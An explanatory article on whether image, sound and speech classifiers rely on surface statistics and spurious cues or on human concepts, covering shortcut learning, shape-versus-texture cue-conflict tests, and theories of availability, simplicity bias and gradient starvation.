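# Surface statistics or human concepts: what image, sound and speech classifiers rely on

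## What it means for a classifier to use a concept

A perceptual classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "cat", "applause" or "Alzheimer's disease", to an image or recording. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained one on only the silent stretches of recorded speech tests, and it still separated Alzheimer's patients from healthy people with 98.9% accuracy (*Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*). When they removed background noise, evened out the volume and trained again, accuracy fell to 63.1%.

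This is probably because the background noise differed between the patients' recordings and the others. The classifier's output was labelled "Alzheimer's disease", but it depended largely on recording conditions. More generally, a correct label from an image, sound or speech classifier does not show whether the model responded to what the label names or to something that happened to accompany it in the training data. This matters when someone uses the model in another clinic, where the accompanying feature may be missing or may be associated with a different label.

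### Training and testing

An engineer starts with a collection of inputs, say photographs, and a label for each one. The model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights. It receives a photograph as a grid of numbers and returns a score for every possible label. A loss function compares those scores with the correct label and yields a single number, high when the model is wrong. An optimisation procedure, usually a form of gradient descent, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this number, and goes through the collection many times. In symbols, training looks for a function *f* that makes

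R(*f*) = E[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*)]

small, where *x* is an input, *y* its label, ℓ the loss, and E the average over the source of the data.

The formula does not refer to the reason for an answer. Freiesleben (2023) explains in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that, if all mistakes are equally bad, the best possible classifier picks the label with the highest probability given the input. Anything that shifts this probability is therefore useful, and a hiss that correlates with the diagnosis can be as useful as a halting sentence.

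To check the result, the engineer holds back a random part of the collection and measures accuracy on it after training. This is an in-distribution test, in which training and test inputs come from the same source by the same procedure. It detects a model that has only memorised its examples, but not one that relies on an accompanying cue, because a random split leaves the cue in both the training and test data.

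*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple three-layer network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than chance once location no longer indicated the shape. At least three rules would have produced the high test score: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Only pictures that break the training pattern can distinguish these rules. For instance, a network that counted white pixels would make mistakes if the shapes varied in size.

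Large models have the same problem. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different models with equally good test scores. They trained 50 copies of a standard image network that differed only in the random seed, and the copies' accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, stayed within about a tenth of a percentage point of 75.9%. In every field they examined, models with near-equal scores behaved differently under harder tests. For example, they built 1,000 models to predict eye pressure from genetic data, all of which performed about equally well on British test subjects. The models' performance varied widely on "non-British" subjects, and the rank correlation between their scores on the two groups was only 0.135.

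Sometimes a cue predicts the label better than the named property does. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, which may have been based on information outside the photograph. A model would therefore have to use the ink to reach the best possible test accuracy.

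### The models and their inputs

A network's design limits which cues it can pick up. A convolutional neural network (CNN) passes small filters over an image. Each filter responds to a local pattern such as an edge, and later layers combine neighbouring responses over larger and larger areas. Because a CNN applies the same filters everywhere, it has difficulty using location, and Geirhos and colleagues note that it could not have learned the location rule in the star-and-moon task.

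A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses attention to calculate how much weight each patch should give to every other. Distant parts of the image can therefore influence one another from the first layer.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of an image network and a text network trained together to match images with their captions. To classify a picture, a user writes a phrase for each candidate label, such as "a photo of a cat", and picks the phrase that matches best. The user can change the list of labels without retraining the model.

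Audio classifiers usually work from a spectrogram, an image of sound that plots time horizontally and frequency vertically and shows energy as brightness. A steady hum appears as a horizontal line and a clap as a vertical stripe. Liu and colleagues printed spectrograms of two silent segments, one from a patient and one from a healthy speaker, and the difference is easy to see.

### Surface statistics, spurious cues and shortcuts

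A surface statistic is a measurable regularity of the raw signal that can predict a label even when the thing the label names is absent. Examples are local texture, the energy in a frequency band and the length of a silence. The phrase goes back to *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities* (2017), in which Jo and Bengio asked how CNNs could score so well on test sets yet fail on images with tiny, deliberate alterations. They proposed that natural photographs share many statistics, so a network can do well on new photographs of the same kind without learning any abstraction.

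A spurious cue goes with a label in one dataset because of how the data arose, not because of what the label means. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, traces such cues to either the world itself or the way people collected the data. Waterbirds live near water, so photographs of them tend to show water in the background. A photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures comes from the way someone collected them. Whether a cue is spurious depends on the task, so a cue can accompany the label in every image and still be spurious. If the task were to name the habitat, the water would be relevant and the bird would be the spurious cue.

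A shortcut is a decision rule, so it is a property of the model. It works on data like the training data but fails when an accompanying cue disappears or changes. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for example by a metal token on the scan. By combining this with each hospital's pneumonia rate, the detector predicted pneumonia reasonably well, but not on scans from new hospitals. The token is a spurious cue but hardly a surface statistic, since it is an object in its own right, whereas a zebra's stripes are a surface statistic but not spurious.

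Researchers often call reliance on such cues the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Germany in the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. His owner, a schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten, believed that Hans could calculate. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes tests of this ability. Hans gave the number on a card correctly in 98% of trials when the questioner knew it, but in only 8% when nobody present did. When he wore large blinders, he was right in 89% of trials with the questioner in view and 6% with the questioner out of view. Hans was reacting to a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without realizing it when the taps reached the right number. He relied on this movement even when it led to a wrong answer. When Pfungst asked for 3 plus 4 but kept still until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14 times.

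Earlier trials with smaller blinders had nearly led to the conclusion that Hans did not need to see the questioner's signal. In 39 of 108 trials nobody could be sure whether he had seen the questioner, and 72% of his answers in those trials were right. Von Osten counted them as trials in which Hans had not seen the questioner. Experimenters who try to remove a cue from a photograph or a recording can likewise leave some of it behind.

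The 2020 paper by Geirhos and colleagues groups cases like these under the name "shortcut learning". Psychologists already spoke of "unintended cue learning" in animals, such as rats that seemed to see colours in a maze but were smelling the paint, and computer scientists had spoken of dataset bias. The paper arranges decision rules as nested sets. Many rules fit the training data, fewer also pass an in-distribution test, and fewer still hold on data that differ systematically from the training data (an out-of-distribution test). Shortcuts pass the in-distribution test but fail the out-of-distribution test. The paper also borrows the maxim from animal psychology that nobody should credit a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut explains the result adequately. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) still uses the older name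 "Clever Hans" for the same behaviour.

### Two demands

Philosophers disagree about what concepts are. Freiesleben avoids the dispute by looking at what concepts do: someone who has learned a concept can tell fairly competently which things fall under it, and can handle cases never met before. A definition for classifiers can rest on behaviour in the same way. A classifier uses a concept if its answer survives changes to everything except the named property, and if its answer changes when that property changes. Let *c* stand for the named property and *e* for everything else in the input. Then

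*f*(*c*, *e*) = *f*(*c*, *e*′) for any other surroundings *e*′, and

*f*(*c*, *e*) ≠ *f*(*c*′, *e*) whenever *c*′ calls for a different label.

Each demand is too easy to meet on its own. A classifier that answers "cat" to every picture meets the first. A classifier that recognises cats only on sofas meets the second as long as every picture shows a sofa, but it would miss a cat in a garden.

Real models meet the demands to a degree. Freiesleben compares them to a child who adds positive numbers correctly but fails with negative ones. The demands are also harder to test than the symbols suggest, because an experimenter can rarely change only one thing. *What is Missing?* (2026), a study of how image networks respond to absent concepts, points out that anyone who removes something from a photograph has to fill the gap, and the filling may introduce concepts of its own. If accuracy then drops,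 the cause may be the missing object or the patch that replaced it.

### Four kinds of test case

Two facts describe each picture in the waterbird example: whether the bird is a waterbird, and whether there is water behind it.

| | Water behind the bird (cue present) | Land behind the bird (cue absent) |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird (named property present) | Common in ordinary test sets | Rare or missing |
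| Landbird (named property absent) | Rare or missing | Common in ordinary test sets |

A rule that uses the bird is right in all four cells, while a rule that uses the background is right only in the two common ones. If a share *q* of the test pictures falls in the rare cells, the background rule scores 1 − *q*. When *q* is 2%, it scores 98%, only two points below the bird rule. When all four cells hold equal numbers of pictures, it scores 50%, the same as random guessing.

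A good test needs both of the rare cells, waterbirds over land and landbirds over water. A model that answers "waterbird" only when it detects both a waterbird and water gets the first cell wrong and the second right. A model that answers "waterbird" when it detects either one gets only the second cell wrong. A test with just one of these cells would therefore fail to show that one of the models relies on the background.

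In Hans's public performances, the head jerk coincided with the right number, so Pfungst had to create trials in which it did not. The Alzheimer's data lack the equivalent cases, which would be patients and healthy speakers each recorded under the other group's conditions.

### Where the contrast blurs

Some surface statistics are part of what a label means. Stripes help make a zebra recognisable, and a field of wheat is mostly texture. Geirhos and colleagues accept that texture is one of the attributes that define an object, but object to models that treat it as the whole definition. People also use context, and react faster to objects in expected surroundings, but their answers worsen much less than a model's when the surroundings are missing. Human practice is also not always the right standard, since a doctor might welcome a model that finds a real sign of disease that doctors overlook.

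Freiesleben illustrates the gradations with a network that tells sweaters from shoes. The network could use overall shape, which defines the two classes, or laces and pleats, which people also use as clues. It could also use a fabric texture typical of sweaters, which people ignore, or colours and backgrounds peculiar to one dataset. The fabric texture is a surface statistic, but it isn't spurious, because it predicts sweaters in new photographs as well as in old ones. Freiesleben also argues that networks must learn more than spurious features, because engineers successfully reuse parts of a trained network for other tasks. This is a good argument that networks don't rely only on one dataset's backgrounds, but it gives little reason to think they use shape rather than texture, since a texture detector could be just as reusable.

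A claim that a classifier uses a concept therefore has to name the property the classifier relies on. For example, a model could recognise sweaters by their shape without recognising them by their knit, or the reverse.

### Kinds of evidence

D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of "stress test", which check model behaviour that an ordinary test set does not. A stratified test compares accuracy across subgroups, such as the four cells above. A shifted test uses data that differ from the training data in a specific way. In a contrastive test, researchers modify individual inputs and check whether the model's answer changes unexpectedly. This third design comes closest to meeting the two demands. The table lists all three alongside the other kinds of evidence about classifiers.

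| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | How often is the model right on data from the same source? |
| Theory | Under what conditions does training favour one cue over another? |
| Stratified test | Does accuracy drop in the rare combinations of property and cue? |
| Cue conflict: two cues in one input point to different labels | Which cue wins? |
| Suppression test: experimenters weaken one cue | How much accuracy depends on that cue? |
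| Adversarial and synthetic inputs | Does the model respond to patterns that people do not notice or recognise? |
| Shifted test: new places, backgrounds or styles | Does the decision rule still work when the surroundings change? |
| Study of the model's internal activity | What information does the model carry, and does its answer depend on it? |

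## Theory: why training can favour surface cues

As in the star-and-moon task, several rules can fit the same training pictures equally well. If outline and fur both identify every cat, minimising the training error cannot select the rule the engineer wanted. Which rule the network learns then depends on the starting weights, the optimisation procedure and how easily the network can compute each rule. If fur is slightly less reliable than outline, the loss favours outline, but only through the few pictures in which the two cues disagree.

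*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is the share of cases in which the cue alone indicates the right label. Availability is how easily a network can extract and use the cue. A cue is more available if it covers more of the image or takes fewer steps of computation to recover.

### A worked example

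A linear classifier with two inputs shows how availability can matter. It computes the score

*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

and answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The label *y* is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The shape feature is *x*₁ = *y* and the texture feature is *x*₂ = 3*y*, so both predict the label perfectly, but texture is three times as large.

Training starts with both weights at zero and uses the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−*ys*)). For each picture, gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to

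*g* · (*yx*₁, *yx*₂) = *g* · (1, 3), where *g* = 1/(1 + e^(*ys*)).

The factor *g* is the error signal, which equals ½ at the start and approaches zero as the classifier becomes confidently right. Every picture changes the weights in the same direction, so the shape and texture weights always have the ratio 1 to 3. If the weights are *c* and 3*c*, shape contributes *c* × 1 = *c* to a cat's score, and texture contributes 3*c* × 3 = 9*c*. Texture contributes nine times as much because the size of its feature affects both the gradient and the score.

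A picture with a cat's shape and a dog's texture gets the score *c* − 9*c* = −8*c*, so the classifier labels it "dog". More training increases *c* but never changes the label.

If texture is right only 90% of the time while shape stays perfect, the average push on the texture weight is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 2.4, so the first step moves the weights in the direction (1, 2.4). A cat with a dog's texture then gets a score proportional to 1 − 2.4 × 3 = −6.2, so the classifier still labels it by texture, although texture is the less predictive cue.

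Later steps correct this. The error signal fades for pictures in which the cues agree but stays large for those in which they conflict, and these push the shape weight up and the texture weight down. With a learning rate of 0.1, the model starts to follow shape when the cues conflict after roughly 100 steps. The texture weight then levels off while the shape weight keeps growing, ever more slowly. This fits a known result for linear models, reviewed in *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD* (2025). Gradient descent tends towards the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes, and here that boundary uses shape alone.

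### Varying predictivity and availability separately

Hermann and colleagues built artificial datasets in which they could set each property independently. Every example had a core cue that was 90% accurate and a shortcut cue that was no more accurate. They embedded both in a list of 100 numbers and scaled up the shortcut to make it more available. They compared each trained network's reliance on the shortcut with that of a statistically optimal classifier.

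When the cues were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the larger one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the larger cue even when it was less predictive, for example when it was 64 times as large but right only 85% of the time. This bias was stronger in deeper networks. Availability also depended on how easy a cue was to decode, since the networks relied less on a cue that the experimenters had passed through extra nonlinear layers.

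Linear models showed little bias in the experiments, unlike in the worked example. This is probably because the cues in these datasets were noisy, so there was a single best way to weight them. If one cue is made 64 times as large, a linear model can compensate, given enough training, with a weight 1/64 the size. In the worked example, the model favours texture either because the two cues carry identical information or because training has only just begun. In the experiments, adding one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a clear bias.

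Hermann and colleagues also proved a result for very wide two-layer networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. These networks are more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger product *aμ*, where *a* is the cue's size and *μ* rises with its predictivity. They can therefore be more sensitive to a large cue than to a smaller, more predictive one. The difference between cues appears only in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure, so the proof is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

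The same pattern appeared in images. The researchers trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer CNN, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network relied too heavily on the circle, even if the square predicted the label better. In photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, the network relied on the background more than was justified by how well it predicted the label. Enlarging the bird or removing the background's colour reduced this reliance.

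### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple functions before complex ones, or instead of them. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports an extreme case on artificial data. In one dataset, a single threshold on one input was enough to separate the classes. Any of the other inputs was also enough on its own, but required several thresholds because the classes alternated in five bands along it. The networks used only the single-threshold input. Their accuracy fell to chance when that input was scrambled, but did not fall when all the others were scrambled together. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks.

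*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) describes how a network can learn simple solutions before complex ones. A network that starts with very small weights can go through plateaus, during which its loss barely changes. On the first plateau after learning begins, it computes a function that a single-unit network could compute, and it effectively gains units after each further plateau. In linear networks, the weights for a pattern in the data initially grow exponentially, at a rate set by how strongly the pattern correlates with the label. If one pattern's correlation is twice another's, its weights grow a hundredfold in the time the other's grow tenfold.

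The amount of data also matters. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The total length for a rule is

*L* + *N* × *D*,

where *L* is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, *N* is the number of examples, and *D* is the number of bits per example needed to correct its predictions. A simple shortcut has a small *L* but a larger *D*. In the worked example, texture that is right 90% of the time costs about 0.47 bits per picture and perfect shape costs none. If the shape rule took 10,000 more bits to describe, it would become the shorter option at about 21,000 pictures. If texture were right 99% of the time, this would take about 124,000 pictures.

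Marty and colleagues tested the idea on coloured handwritten digits. With more data, networks switched from using colour to using the digit's shape. In another version, each image also carried one of many small watermarks that predicted the label better than the digit did. More data then moved the networks away from the digit and towards memorising watermarks. Across all the variants, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Extra data can therefore lead networks to abandon a simple shortcut, but it can also lead them to learn a complicated one. The theory assumes that each candidate rule uses a separate cue, whereas real networks often blend cues.

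In these results, "simple" can mean having few thresholds, few units or a short description. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that the notions of simplicity in the literature are not equivalent. None of these notions implies that texture is always simpler than shape.

The choice of optimiser can also change the bias. In *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), a three-layer network relied heavily on a simple spurious cue when trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a small batch of examples. It used the complex core cue more when trained with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyses linear networks and finds that ordinary gradient descent learns strong patterns first, while an idealised version of Muon, a newer optimiser, learns all patterns at the same speed.

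### Gradient starvation

Gradient starvation occurs when a network learns one cue and this removes the error signal it needed to learn another. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes frequent features hindering the learning of rarer ones.

The worked example shows this effect in the version where both cues are perfect. When the shape weight reaches 0.5, the texture weight is 1.5 and a cat's score is 0.5 + 4.5 = 5. The error signal *g* has then fallen from 0.5 to about 0.007. With the same shape weight and no texture, it would be about 0.38, so texture has cut the signal for learning shape by a factor of more than 50.

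*Gradient Starvation* (2020) shows this with points on a plane. A curved boundary using both coordinates separated the two classes well. When the researchers shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could barely separate them, a network with 500 hidden units learned to use only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, standard regularisation and switching to Adam did not restore the curved boundary. Adam's advantage in *The Rich and the Simple* therefore does not hold for every dataset.

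LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a similar result for a network trained by ordinary SGD. The label depended on whether two inputs were equal or different, so neither predicted it alone. A third input, the shortcut, matched the label in nearly every example. The network learned the shortcut exponentially fast, which suppressed learning of the other two inputs. As the total number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and 0% on examples where it conflicts. Without the shortcut, the network would have learned the real rule from the same amount of data.

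The proof requires the share of conflicting examples to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. In simulations with a larger share, the network eventually learned the real rule in separate units, but the units that detected the shortcut remained.

Shortcuts can also have causes other than gradient starvation. *Gradient Starvation* proposes penalising large outputs so that the network never becomes confident enough to stop learning. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) showed that shortcuts can remain in linear networks despite this penalty. When most examples share a cue and the examples within each group vary, the best-fitting linear function still gives that cue more influence.

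### Spectral bias

Spectral bias is the tendency of networks to learn smooth functions before rapidly changing ones. In experiments reported in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018), networks trained to reproduce a sum of sine waves fitted the low-frequency waves first, even when the high-frequency ones had larger amplitudes. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) calculates that, for functions of one variable, learning time grows with the square of the frequency, so a wave with ten times the frequency takes about a hundred times as long to learn.

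The frequency of an image describes how quickly brightness changes from one pixel to the next, while the frequency of a learned function describes how quickly the network's output changes as one image gradually turns into another. Concluding that networks should learn coarse outlines before fine texture confuses these two kinds of frequency.

A classifier could multiply each pixel by the matching value in a fine checkerboard and add up the results. It would respond to very high image frequencies, but its output would be a linear function of the image, which is about as smooth as a function can be. Another classifier could use only average brightness, the lowest image frequency, and change its answer at every small increase. That would be a high-frequency function and hard to learn.

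In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil (2021) distinguished the two kinds of frequency and found spectral bias in modern image classifiers. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, found that networks learn image frequencies in no fixed order. In each of their four sets of artificial images, one class contained only a single band of frequencies. Networks learned to recognise that class first in all four sets, even when its band was the highest. On photographs, zebras and hummingbirds were among the classes learned fastest, and both had distinctive frequency profiles. The resulting shortcuts involved texture in some classes and shape in others.

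### Architecture or data

Researchers give two broad explanations for texture reliance, and the first is architecture. A CNN's small early filters can detect fur but not the arrangement of a whole animal. Many CNNs also use max pooling, which divides a layer's output into small blocks and keeps only the largest value in each (*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy*, 2025). This makes the network tolerant of small shifts but discards exact positions, which matter less for detecting a repeated pattern than for detecting a precise spatial arrangement.

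If this explanation is right, CNNs should keep favouring texture when the training data change, and networks with long-range connections should favour it less when trained on the same data. *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (Kayyam, 2026) argues for this explanation.

The other explanation is the data and the training objective. Texture predicts most labels in ordinary photographs, and the loss doesn't reward learning more than that. On this view, a CNN should switch to shape when texture stops predicting the label, and different architectures should come to rely on similar cues when trained on the same pictures. The results of Wang and colleagues favour this view, since what the networks learned first depended on which frequencies distinguished the classes.

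The fully connected networks tested by Hermann and colleagues took shortcuts even though they had no local filters or pooling. Shortcut learning in general therefore does not require either, though they could still make texture the most available cue in photographs. Both explanations may be partly right, because a cue's availability depends on the network as well as the data.

### How far the theory reaches

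Several of the proofs use the neural tangent kernel, an approximation for extremely wide networks. It assumes that each weight moves so little during training that the network's output is nearly a linear function of the weights. This makes the mathematics tractable but leaves out much of how ordinary networks learn new internal features.

| Result | What the proof or derivation assumes | Evidence from deeper or more realistic networks |
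|---|---|---|
| Availability bias (Hermann and colleagues) | Two layers, extreme width, little noise, an approximate formula for ReLU units | Experiments with ResNet-18 |
| Simplicity bias (Zhang and colleagues) | Small starting weights; detailed dynamics only for certain two-layer networks | Experiments with several architectures |
| Gradient starvation (*Gradient Starvation*) | Any depth but extreme width, two classes, two interacting cues | Experiments with CNNs |
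| Suppression of the real rule (LaBonte and Muthukumar) | Two layers, ordinary SGD, very rare conflicts | None: the simulations also use two layers |
| Influence of majority cues (Lim and colleagues) | Linear network, data in bell-shaped clusters | Experiments with ResNet-18 |
| Spectral bias (Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*) | Extreme width; the worked-out case has data spread evenly over a sphere | Measurements by Fridovich-Keil |

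The theorems also start from cues that are already defined. For a real photograph, nobody knows beforehand how available fur is compared with outline. Lim and colleagues measured the availability of shortcuts in ResNet-18, but they identified those shortcuts by inspecting the network's predictions.

Even in the simple models, whether training favours surface cues depends on the number of training steps in the worked example, the share of conflicts in the XOR model and the amount of data in the compression account. The theory gives good reason to expect shortcuts, but only tests on a particular model can show whether that model relies on one.

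## Images that set shape against texture

The best-known test of whether an image classifier relies on shape or texture uses pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. One has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People call it a cat, while ResNet-50, a 50-layer CNN trained on ImageNet, scores "Indian elephant" highest. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, showed 1,280 such pictures to people and to four CNNs.

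The researchers had first tried removing texture by using black silhouettes and edge drawings, on which the networks did much worse than people. The networks may have needed the missing texture, but they may also have failed because these images look so unlike the photographs in their training data. Pictures with conflicting shape and texture cues look more like photographs, which reduces the second problem.

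### How the test works

The researchers collected 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories such as bear, bottle, car, clock and knife. They also collected 48 texture images, three per category. For an animal, the texture was a close-up of skin or fur. Bottles and clocks have no such distinctive surface, so for man-made objects the researchers often used a picture crowded with copies of the object. They kept only images that all four networks classified correctly.

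They then merged pairs of images by style transfer, which uses the internal activity of a CNN. At a given layer, filter *i* produces a response *F*ᵢₖ at each position *k* in the image. The Gram matrix of that layer has the entries

*G*ᵢⱼ = Σₖ *F*ᵢₖ*F*ⱼₖ,

each of which measures how strongly two filters respond in the same places. If one filter's responses at three positions are 1, 0 and 2, and another's are 0, 3 and 1, the entry is 1 × 0 + 0 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 2. Shuffling the three positions does not change this sum. The matrix therefore keeps information about which patterns occur together but not about where they occur, which makes it a reasonable description of texture.

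Style transfer adjusts the pixels of a new image *x* to make

α‖*F*(*x*) − *F*(object)‖² + β‖*G*(*x*) − *G*(texture)‖²

small, usually summing over several layers. The first term preserves the layout of the object photograph, and the second brings in the patterns of the texture image. The constants α and β set the balance between them.

The researchers made five pictures for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category. They left out the 80 pictures whose shape and texture came from the same category, so 1,200 counted towards the result.

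Ten people took the main test. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern that limited further visual processing. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to choose one of 16 categories by clicking its icon. The researchers asked them which category they saw, without mentioning shape or texture. For the networks, the researchers grouped ImageNet's 1,000 labels into the same 16 categories.

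If *S* is the number of answers that match the shape and *T* the number that match the texture, then

shape bias = *S* / (*S* + *T*).

The shape bias score excludes answers that match neither shape nor texture. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

One control experiment used silhouettes filled with texture instead of style transfer. People still mostly chose the shape, but the networks preferred texture less strongly, so the strength of that preference depends partly on how the images are made. A network trained on Open Images, another photograph collection, had a texture bias similar to that of a network trained on ImageNet.

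### Training on stylised images

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the networks used texture because texture was enough to classify ImageNet. To test this, they gave every ImageNet photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that local texture no longer indicated the label. They used a different style-transfer method from the one that produced the test images. A ResNet-50 trained on the restyled photographs had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% when trained on the originals.

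They confirmed that the stylised images required more than local patterns by training BagNets, CNNs restricted to small image patches. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels included the right label in its top five predictions for 70% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but for only 10% of stylised ones. The figures for ResNet-50 were 92.9% and 79.0%.

The paper therefore claimed that CNNs trained on ImageNet classify mainly by texture, and that this comes from the data rather than the architecture. The second claim has stronger support, because the same architecture gave opposite results after different training.

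The paper also credited shape-based recognition with practical benefits, but the evidence for these is weaker. The network trained only on stylised images resisted many distortions better than the standard network, but its average error on a benchmark of 15 kinds of image corruption was slightly higher. Another network, trained on both stylised and ordinary images and then on ordinary ones alone, did slightly better than the standard network on ImageNet and clearly better at locating objects. But *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured its shape bias at only 23%, about the same as the standard network's 22%. Its advantages therefore probably don't come from a preference for shape, at least as this test measures it.

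### Changing the score with ordinary training images

*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) found that the usual practice of training on random crops contributes to texture bias. These crops can cover as little as 8% of a photograph. A crop that small often cuts off an animal's outline but keeps its fur. When the researchers trained ResNet-50 on central crops instead, its shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%.

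They then added changes like those people see in daily life, such as blur and different colours. The table shows the cumulative effect of these changes on ResNet-50.

| Training images | Answered by shape | Answered by texture | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random crops | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Also colour distortion, blur and noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
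| Also crops of at least 64% of the image | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Also more frequent changes and longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The share of pictures that the network classified by shape more than tripled, so the higher score reflects a real change in how it handled shape. Its answers still matched neither shape nor texture in about 40% of pictures. Its accuracy fell by 5.5 percentage points on ordinary photographs but rose from 22.4% to 30.5% on hand-drawn sketches.

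Architecture had a smaller effect. Replacing the convolutions in a ResNet-50 with local attention gave a shape bias of 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the original. This counts against the architectural explanation that Kayyam defends, although local attention does not test the effect of long-range connections. Hermann and colleagues also trained CNNs to name either the large or the small letter in images where many small copies of one letter form a large version of another. The networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one.

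### Very large models and image generators

Later models scored much higher. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports a shape bias of 87% for a vision transformer trained on about four billion images. This model was larger than earlier ones and trained on more data, so its score doesn't show which difference mattered.

Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, obtained even higher shape bias scores by turning image generators into classifiers. Imagen and Stable Diffusion are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures to match a text description. To classify a picture, the researchers added noise to it and had the model restore it once for each category, with prompts such as "A bad photo of a dog". They chose the category whose restored pictures were closest to the original. Imagen had a shape bias of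 99% and Stable Diffusion 93%. Parti, which is not a diffusion model and computes the probability of a picture directly, scored 92%.

This could mean that learning to generate images teaches a model about shape. But the noise used in diffusion also hides fine texture, which probably explains part of the diffusion models' scores, though not Parti's. An ordinary classifier, ResNet-50, scored 57% when trained with the same kind of noise, up from 21%, and 78% when noise was also added during the test.

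The wording of the labels can affect the score. With the same image network and pictures, CLIP scored 80% when the researchers used one phrase for each category, but 57% when they combined 80 phrases.

### Models that take instructions

A vision-language model connects an image network to a language model so it can answer questions about pictures. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) asked such models which of the 16 categories best described each conflict picture. The models' shape biases ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%. The CLIP network that many of them used to process images scored about 60%, and most of the models scored higher.

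The researchers also compared 11 of the models directly with their own image networks and found a statistically significant difference in reliance on shape in only four cases. Two of those models relied on shape more than their image networks did and two relied on it less, so the comparison does not show that language generally makes models rely more on shape.

Instructions had a clearer effect. The shape bias of InternVL-Chat 1.1 varied between 49% and 72% depending on the prompt, with little change in how often it recognised one of the two cues. An automated search found the most effective prompts using the test pictures, so they might work less well on new pictures. People also respond only partly to such instructions. When Geirhos and colleagues told participants to ignore shape and report the texture, the participants' shape bias fell from 96% to about 70%.

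In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) looked at why some preferences resist prompting. They tested recent open models on seven other conflicts, such as an object in the left half of an image against one in the right half. Four models followed a prompt about the left or right half at least 99.8% of the time. Another conflict combined the coarse structure of one object with the fine detail of another, and prompts to report the coarse structure succeeded only 57% to 68% of the time.

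Probes, which are small classifiers trained on the models' internal activity, suggest a reason. They identified the objects in the left and right halves almost perfectly but did much worse with the coarse and fine objects. A prompt can help a language model choose between cues only if information about both reaches it in a usable form. Adding trained inputs to the image network partly overcame this limit, raising the success rate for coarse structure to about 99% in the two models tested.

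### Training on simulated infant vision

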